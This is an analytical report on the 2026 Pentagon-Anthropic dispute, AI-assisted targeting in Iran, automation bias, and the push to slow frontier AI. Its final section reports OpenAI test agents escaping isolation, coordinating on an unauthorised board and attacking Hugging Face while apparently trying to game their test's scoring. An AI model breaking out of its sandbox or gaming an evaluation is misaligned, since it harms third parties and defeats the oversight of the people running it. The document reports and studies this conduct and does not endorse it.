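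The majority deferred to that judgment on the remaining questions. It concluded that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, which would have taken time and money. It also concluded that he could act before hearing from Anthropic because speed was needed. Yet he had given the Pentagon six months to keep using Claude. Officials can reasonably call a product unsafe and still need months to replace it, but six months was also long enough to let Anthropic reply.

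On free speech, the two courts drew opposite conclusions about why the government had acted. The D.C. Circuit judges noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon removed it only after it rejected a contract term. This is strong evidence that the contract mattered, but it does not explain why Michael counted the company's press statements against it. The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different measures. Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which a dispute over a Pentagon contract cannot easily justify, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from Pentagon work.

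### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also said the judges had ignored evidence of retaliation and that their ruling conflicted with the circuit's earlier decisions on fair procedure. One of those decisions is probably the court's August ruling that Hesai, a Chinese technology company, was entitled to notice and a chance to reply before the Pentagon labelled it a military company.

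Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the petition (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The administration opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to accept because the two courts disagree about whether a supplier's public statements led to its exclusion, and the majority's definition could cover most software companies.

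The full court rarely grants such petitions, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant this one. He noted that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition is known since then.

For now, Claude is barred from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on Pentagon contracts, but other agencies may use it. The limits of the ban are unclear for contractors. A missile maker whose payroll software uses Claude, for example, might not know whether this counts as part of performing its contract. Some companies may find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether, which would partly bring about the boycott that Hegseth had no authority to order.

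### Replacing Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved months earlier. The Pentagon slightly missed its deadline, but it took little more than six months to replace a model built into many of its systems.

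This suggests the models are easier to replace than the platforms around them. It also supports Michael's point that the Pentagon should never have relied on one company's model for classified work, whatever it thought of Anthropic's limits.

The cost is harder to judge because the Pentagon has not published a figure. Trade associations told Lin that some of their members had to re-engineer products to keep their military contracts. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had a strong interest in saying so and gave no test results. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. That comparison is better evidence of the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not yet build agents or work inside an email inbox, than of any model's quality.

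Other parts of the government moved closer to Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. News reports cited by the California court said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model. Michael treated Mythos as a separate national security matter because of its unusual ability to find and repair such flaws. Officials can reasonably accept a risk in one setting and not in another, but that is hard to justify if they believe the supplier might commit sabotage.

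Michael gave a simpler explanation on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He said the company was a supply chain risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two limits in the court record.

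### Who should decide

The government's best argument is accountability. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but nobody elected Amodei. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. If every supplier set its own forbidden uses, commanders would have to remember which model could be used for what, and a new chief executive could change the rules. On this view, an AI company should have no more say over missions than a rifle maker does, and if it dislikes what the law allows, it should try to persuade Congress, as any citizen would.

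Anthropic's best argument is that the developer of a model has seen it fail in ways that a new customer has not. If the developer thinks the model will attack the wrong people, it should be free to say so and refuse the sale. Similarly, a crane manufacturer marks a crane with the heaviest load it can lift, and the buyer's legal right to lift something heavier doesn't make the crane any stronger. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, which suggests that he wasn't trying to seize control of military decisions.

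The crane comparison works well for autonomous weapons but badly for surveillance. Claude might be very good at analysing Americans' data, which is part of what worries Anthropic. On surveillance, the company was judging what a government should be allowed to do, so the argument that elected officials should decide is stronger. Anthropic can answer that elected officials never really decided, because Congress wrote the surveillance laws before the technology existed. That is a good reason for Congress to act and for a company to decline surveillance work in the meantime, but a weaker reason for the company to expect the Pentagon to accept its view as a condition of sale.

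Both arguments are consistent with the Pentagon simply no longer buying Claude and Anthropic no longer selling it. The government's strongest reason for going further is that other companies' products contained Claude, so cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not have removed it. But the Pentagon could have told its contractors which systems had to be free of Claude, and Justice Department lawyers acknowledged in the California case that it could do so separately from the first designation.

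Because of how the Pentagon ended the relationship, its other suppliers now have a reason to keep quiet if they find a model unreliable for some military task, or to leave that limit out of their contracts. The Pentagon also has fewer independent testers who might discover the problem.

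## 2026: what the use of AI in operations shows about speed and risk

While the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over the limits on Claude, American forces used it, according to press reports, in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the war with Iran. That war began on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and on its first day American missiles hit a school. These operations are the best public evidence so far on whether faster adoption of AI makes war safer or the United States more secure.

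### Four arguments for speed

A rival is less likely to attack if it expects the attack to fail. If American forces had thousands of cheap drones and could find targets for them in minutes, Chinese planners could not count on seizing Taiwan before help arrived, so they might not try. Kathleen Hicks made roughly this case for Replicator. The main objection is that China can buy drones and software too, so both sides get faster without becoming safer. Annett and Giordano add that such competition makes organisations less willing to evaluate AI in depth. The objection is weaker for weapons that help a defender more than an attacker, because drones that sink landing ships protect an island even if both sides have them. It is stronger if speed lets either side destroy the other's missiles and headquarters on the first day, because each side then has a reason to strike first in a crisis.

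Supporters also expect better targeting to save civilians, because software that combines many sources may detect a family that a tired analyst would miss. Critics answer that an army that finds targets faster will strike more of them. An army that attacks 100 targets with a 2 percent error rate makes two wrong strikes. If software halves the error rate but lets the army attack 1,000 targets, it makes ten. Total harm rises unless the error rate falls by a larger factor than the number of strikes grows. Supporters can reply that commanders would have attacked the same 1,000 targets anyway, only more slowly, and that a shorter war also spares civilians. Whether AI reduces civilian harm therefore depends on whether it replaces slower strikes or adds new ones.

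Hegseth's January strategy also relied on learning by fielding, or finding faults through real use. A fault in a targeting system may injure or kill civilians or soldiers before anyone finds it.

Finally, militaries fear being slower than the enemy. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile needs automation, and a headquarters that takes hours to decide may lose to one that takes minutes. Critics accept the need for speed in missile defence but worry about it in decisions made at higher levels. A government with ten minutes to respond cannot check whether a warning is false or telephone the other side, and it may use its weapons for fear of losing them.

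### The Caracas raid

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 13 February that the military had used Claude in the operation against Maduro through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Anthropic told Fox News that it could not comment on whether anyone had used Claude in any specific operation.

Nobody has said publicly what Claude did in the Maduro raid. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's report, mentions AI-enabled targeting that helped bomb several sites in Caracas. A Guardian article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre called the model's role unclear and noted that its abilities range from processing PDFs to piloting drones. None of these accounts identifies who checked Claude's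 output.

Venezuela's defence ministry said that 83 people died in the raid. No public evidence links any of those deaths to an AI system. The raid took place on 3 January, six days before Hegseth's order, so it isn't evidence of what the order achieved.

### The war with Iran

Officials have been more open about Iran. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools turned work that took hours or days "into seconds". He did not name the tools, and he said people would always decide what to shoot and when. His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said AI did the initial screening of incoming data so analysts could focus on verification, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Jewish World Review.

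Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the Maven Smart System in detail at a Palantir conference on 12 March. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications on one screen. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed a route and munitions. An officer could find a target and order the strike in one program instead of the eight or nine needed before.

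| | Officials on the record | Press reports | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caracas: system | None named | Claude, through Palantir | Whether the raid depended on it |
| Caracas: task and checks | Nothing | One summary mentions targeting | What Claude did and who reviewed it |
| Iran: systems | Maven and "a variety" of other AI tools | Claude, working inside Maven | Which results came from Claude |
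| Iran: tasks | Screening data, matching units to targets, proposing courses of action | Generating target lists and ranking them | How often staff rejected a suggestion |
| Iran: human checks | Analysts verify; people make the final decisions | Some staff relied too much on Maven | How long a review took |

American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds, but that isn't how long officers had for each, because they had prepared many of the targets beforehand and different teams worked at the same time.

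It is less clear that speed protected American troops. Planners had looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, but Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days. An Army report quoted in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* calls the opening barrage the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. One undetected drone killed six Army reservists at a command post in Kuwait. Some soldiers from the site said that it lacked fortification against drones, and that before the war they had seen intelligence placing it on an Iranian target list. Their experience is a much stronger argument for fielding counter-drone weapons quickly than for making target lists quickly.

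General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that by 10 March Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent. This supports the denial argument, since it suggests Iran could fire far less than before. But the fall could also reflect Iranian rationing, and it came after thousands of strikes by the world's most powerful air force. Officials have not estimated how much smaller the fall would have been without AI. The war also can't be used to test deterrence, because the United States was the attacker.

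### The school in Minab

On 28 February two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian authorities reported at least 175 deaths. The article, a Bloomberg investigation, bases its account of what went wrong on unnamed officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry whose report remains unpublished.

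According to those officials, the error began long before Maven was involved. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

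Staff then entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in past conflicts, but before the attack on Iran, Central Command did much of that work in several minutes. Some of its staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

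No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Hegseth's cuts had shrunk Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and planners had decided not to involve it. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and nobody knows whether one would have caught the mistake.

On 11 March, the New York Times reported that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to "human error in wartime". Later that month, a Ukrainian drone developer in Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Bloomberg's September account doesn't perfectly fit either view. People had failed to update the record, and an officer using paper files could have made the same mistake. But if the officials in Bloomberg's account are right, Maven helped staff move the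 bad record through planning quickly, and some of them wrongly believed that the software was checking it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no reporting shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack the school.

The hurry also came from the administration, which wanted an overwhelming first day. The officials blamed that demand for shortening the time to finalise targets. Maven probably made the demand easier to meet. In a slower review, someone might have looked at a recent satellite image, but the review might equally have relied on the same database.

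In September, UN investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes in Iran (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). They concluded that it had not done everything feasible to verify the target in Minab, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The legal duty to verify applies whatever software the attacker uses. As Human Rights Watch (2026) describes it, the attacker must check that a target is military and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out not to be.

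The UN investigators reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. No available account links this strike to AI.

After the Minab strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and looks for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This improvement came from using Maven in operations, and it may save lives. But engineers could have run such a check on old target lists in peacetime, when they could have found a school on a list without anyone being harmed.

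In October Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold the inquiry's report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. The House and Senate defence bills both contained language to force the report's release, but it is not known to have been released. Until it is, the claims about Maven rest on anonymous officials.

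### When people trust the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice or to stop looking for problems it hasn't flagged. The Central Command staff who expected Maven to catch stale intelligence may have shown this bias.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*). Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students using it noticed the event about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for those without an aid. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, about two-thirds followed it, even though it was contradicted by other instruments that they had learned were always accurate. The students were not pilots and had little at stake, but the study included a comparison group that did the same job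 without the aid, which the public evidence on Maven lacks.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman, 2007) tested a task closer to military work. Volunteers matched friendly units to enemy targets, much as Maven does, using software that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. Correct advice made them faster. Wrong advice made them less accurate, and with the more reliable software, accuracy fell further when it recommended a choice than when it only organised the information. People had good reason to rely on the better software, which left them less prepared for its mistakes. A targeting tool that is right 99 percent of the time could therefore be more dangerous when it is wrong than a less reliable one, though it would still be better overall if it improved the other cases enough.

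In a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not hold for trained officers, but it suggests that an introductory course for three million GenAI.mil users could make some of them more trusting.

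These studies don't show that people are better off without AI. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis computers had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In the 2021 Kabul strike, analysts misidentified the victims without any AI system making the decision for them. The useful question is whether a particular tool leads to fewer deadly mistakes like these.

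### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot used rules written by engineers rather than modern AI, so it is easier to trace how the software, the crews and the rush to deploy together contributed to the shootdowns.

On the night of 22 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The equipment that should have identified it as friendly was not working, probably because of a power failure. Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, based on its flight path. British investigators found that the software's criteria were too broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just the ones Iraq might have. The battery's crew believed they were the target and fired. They had about a minute to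 decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

The crew also lacked information that might have stopped them. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air traffic. The investigators thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado with that information. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it turned.

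Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby until needed, a precaution that depended on people remembering which mode the system was in. On 2 April another unit's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire. The system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

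Patriot batteries also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. No crew could have calculated those interceptions by hand. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile, so even a very low rate of error per sortie made a large share of the engagements mistaken. Patriot destroyed a friendly aircraft about once every 20,000 sorties, yet two of the eleven objects the batteries engaged, or 18 percent, were friendly.

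In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot for decades, blamed what he called undisciplined automation. Engineers had automated whatever they could without working out what job was left for the crew. Tests before the war had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not fully correct the problem or train crews to expect it. Patriot had been in service for about two decades, so the haste was in how the Army upgraded it and sent it to war.

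The Tornado's crew died even though people made the decision to fire, because those people had only a minute and saw only what the software showed them, so they could not provide much of a check. The same problem can occur with target lists. Suppose 1 record in 100 is wrong. A reviewer who examines a new satellite photograph and catches nine out of ten errors reduces that to 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who sees only the old record catches almost none, and adding two more such reviewers makes hardly any difference. Cooper says that "humans are always in the loop", but their ability to catch errors depends heavily on what they can see.

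### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers study escalation through simulations because it is hard to observe safely in real wars. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested five language models in three starting situations, one of them neutral. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at least some of the time, often suddenly, and tended to build up arms. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. The models date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

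Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer language models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

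| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model filled 14 seats, including both sides when it played itself, so 7 percent is a single case. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a lesser nuclear choice. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once. No model chose any of the eight concession options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, which counts against the argument that a faster and more threatening force keeps the peace.

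GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Its share of wins was zero in the open-ended games and 75 percent in those with a deadline. Opponents had learned to predict restraint and kept doing so until GPT-5.2 struck on one of the last turns.

This may be evidence that time pressure causes escalation, but the deadline games also used different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, and these may account for some of the change. The deadline made a loss at the end permanent, which gives a losing player a reason to gamble even with a week to consider each move, but it did not give the models less time to think. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a last chance more than the effect of having little time to decide. Every game was a contest with a winner, and no humans played for comparison. Payne cites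 a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that did include national security experts and found language models significantly more aggressive than the experts.

The results are more relevant to a system like Agent Network, which suggests options to commanders, than to one that decides whether to go to war. Nobody has reported the Pentagon letting a language model make that decision. If the model never suggests a concession, a hurried commander may not think of one. Researchers could test this by giving officers the same crisis with and without a model's suggestions, and with either ten minutes or two hours to decide.

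### Measurements that would settle it

Most of the dispute about targeting could be tested. The Pentagon could take old cases in which it now knows what each site was, and add outdated records like the one for Minab. One group of analysts would review the cases with AI and another without it, using the same satellite images and with the same amount of time. Testers would count the schools and clinics each group approved as targets. They would also count the real targets each group rejected, because otherwise a tool that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

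The test would have to be fairly large. If analysts approve 10 percent of the protected sites by mistake without the tool and 5 percent with it, testers need about 430 protected sites in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, they need about 4,700 in each group. The test would cost very little compared with the war. Repeating it with a tenth of the time would show how much accuracy the analysts lose by hurrying.

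The 13,000 targets in Iran could provide a second set of evidence. Investigators could draw a random sample, establish what each site was and who died there, and compare the error rate with earlier campaigns. To identify the strikes that speed added, they would also need to ask commanders which targets they would have left alone if planning had taken longer. They might learn from Maven's records how long officers looked at each recommendation and how often they rejected one. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the software was excellent or that nobody was checking. Planting errors among the recommendations and seeing whether officers catch them would help distinguish the two.

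If analysts with AI approved fewer schools as targets than analysts without it, even when hurried, the case for fielding such tools quickly would be much stronger, and withholding them from troops would lead to more civilian deaths. If they approved more, Hegseth's rule that delay is the greater risk would be wrong for targeting, however well it worked for office software. The Pentagon has not published these figures for either group. Military Times reported that it has also withheld its annual weapons-testing reports since August, so the public might not see even a good result.

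Deterrence is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe a war that a rival decided not to start. Analysts can check whether China buys military AI faster after each American announcement and whether its forces shorten their procedures for approving a strike. If both happen, the United States will have gained speed but will have less time to think in a crisis.

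## July to December 2026: calls to slow development and Washington's answers

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, and thought it had isolated them. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them. OpenAI took until 20 July to establish that its own agents were probably responsible.

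For years officials had justified fast development as necessary to keep American AI companies ahead of China's. In September the head of an American AI company asked for a slower pace, and the administration refused for much the same reason.

### Amodei's essay and the employees' letter

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that AI companies coordinate the pace of development and let outside evaluators work inside them, and that countries cooperate too. Employees also called for a slower pace in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

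Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right." A company can accept evaluators alone because it gives up some secrecy but little speed. Slowing down alone hurts it much more, since customers and researchers can leave for a competitor that keeps going.

The evaluators could also make coordination easier. Release dates don't reveal what a company is training, so outsiders can't easily check a promise to slow down. Someone working inside the company could see whether a large training run had started and what the staff expected from it. In principle this would help with China as well, since evaluators could see what a training run was for. But the hardest part of Amodei's proposal is getting each country's laboratories to admit evaluators the other government trusts,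 when each government would suspect the other's evaluators of spying.

US antitrust law is another problem, because competitors who agree to delay their products may be breaking it, even if their reason is safety. The companies therefore probably need Washington's help to do what Amodei wants. The government could approve such an agreement or set the pace itself.

Sceptics could reasonably ask who would gain from a slowdown, since slower development tends to protect the leading companies and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers put warnings in a prospectus partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of what Anthropic's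 leaders believe. But a slowdown would also delay Anthropic's revenue, and the best evidence of danger that summer came from a competitor's agents.

### No brakes, and a voluntary accord

On 26 September President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Three days later he vowed not to "stifle" AI, and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined him at the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

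Each company promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes from the text:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and ensure that it does not hack other systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
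3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

American companies already check their accounts in much the same way. Enron had an outside auditor and a board audit committee, and it still collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounting. Congress then required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, made knowingly certifying false ones punishable by prison, and created a body to inspect the auditors. The accord includes no comparable measures. It provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass very different tests.

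| What Amodei asked for | The nearest official response | The main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators embedded in AI companies | An outside auditor or evaluator under the accord | The evaluator need not work inside the company |
| Coordination on the pace of development | Regular meetings of the companies on safety standards | The meetings are about safety practices, not pace |
| Cooperation between countries | Talks with China and a channel for AI incidents | Talking commits neither country to slow down |

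There is a good case for the accord as a first step. Companies that rarely agree signed it within weeks of Amodei's essay, while a law might have taken years. They also agreed in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress could wait to see which kinds of audit find real problems and then require those. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks, however, treated it as an accomplishment and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility", as Basu reported.

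It is much weaker if nothing follows. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people inside OpenAI had already noticed a problem, and another internal team would help only if executives listened to it.

None of the four layers deals specifically with military use. Suppose the Pentagon is running a model on a classified network, and an outside evaluator finds that the same model sometimes escapes its limits. The evaluator reports to the board committee, which must make sure the company fixes the fault. The four layers don't require anyone to warn the Pentagon in the meantime.

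### A new name for AI

Trump signed an order on 29 September telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's image. It cites a poll in which 71 percent of people wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. A week before the order, Trump told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

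Agencies do not have to rewrite existing contracts or regulations. For now the new term, "Super Intelligence", covers exactly what the legal definition of AI covers, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. That includes a program that predicts when an Army truck will need a new engine. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to write into law.

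The order's definition of "Super Intelligence" makes the argument about racing harder to follow. *Superintelligence Strategy* and its critics were arguing about systems vastly better than humans. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." Under the order's definition, winning that race could mean building such a system or selling more chatbots. China's plan to spread AI through its factories now counts as an effort to win the race, although it is poor evidence that Beijing is trying to build systems vastly better than humans.

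### Talks with China

The United States had already used the new term in diplomacy. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, it announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The United States said both sides had agreed to the name, but China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement.

The incident channel may prove the more useful of the two. Suppose an American laboratory's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials in Beijing would see an attack from American computers and have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered it. A call explaining that a test had gone wrong could prevent retaliation, but only if the company had worked out what had happened and told the US government. OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to identify its agents,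 and by then the Chinese government might already have responded.

The channel also gives each government a reason to learn what the other counts as an incident, knowledge that any later agreement would need. But neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either country may build.

### Clayton and the risk of coming second

On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, and their job is to coordinate the government's effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", in the words of Trump's announcement, quoted in Fortune's *Trump names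 national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Trump had compared the Super Intelligence Force to the Space Force, a branch of the military, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét*. The force he created is a task force of officials with no laboratory of its own. Its first assignment is a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, according to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Despite its name, it is very different from the secret government project that Leopold Aschenbrenner expected by 2027 or 2028.

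Its members are unlikely to start from a neutral position on speed. Michael runs the board that can waive Pentagon testing rules, and he led the negotiations with Anthropic that ended in the company's exclusion. Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen backs a super PAC that opposes candidates who want to slow AI deployment, though that is only weak evidence of Kupor's own views. Ferguson's agency helps enforce antitrust law, so he would be well placed to say whether companies could agree on a slower pace without legal risk.

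Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. On CNBC he called AI a national-security matter and rejected halting its development.

His argument is strong in his own field. If a Chinese laboratory were the first to build a system that could find thousands of serious software flaws, American agencies would be defending their networks against something they had never been able to study. A country that is behind also has less to offer in negotiations. Beijing would have little reason to slow down and give up its lead in return for a promise from a competitor that could not overtake it.

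A bigger lead over China would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents came from one of the leading American companies. The remark is also unclear about what the country has to be first at. The United States could have the most capable model and still be second at making its models reliable enough to use in war.

Clayton was also rejecting a halt, while Amodei had asked only for a slower pace. A halt would give rivals as long as they needed to catch up, but a slower pace would use up only part of a lead. Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to win, had proposed using some of its lead to improve safety, and the formal race models mostly support that proposal.

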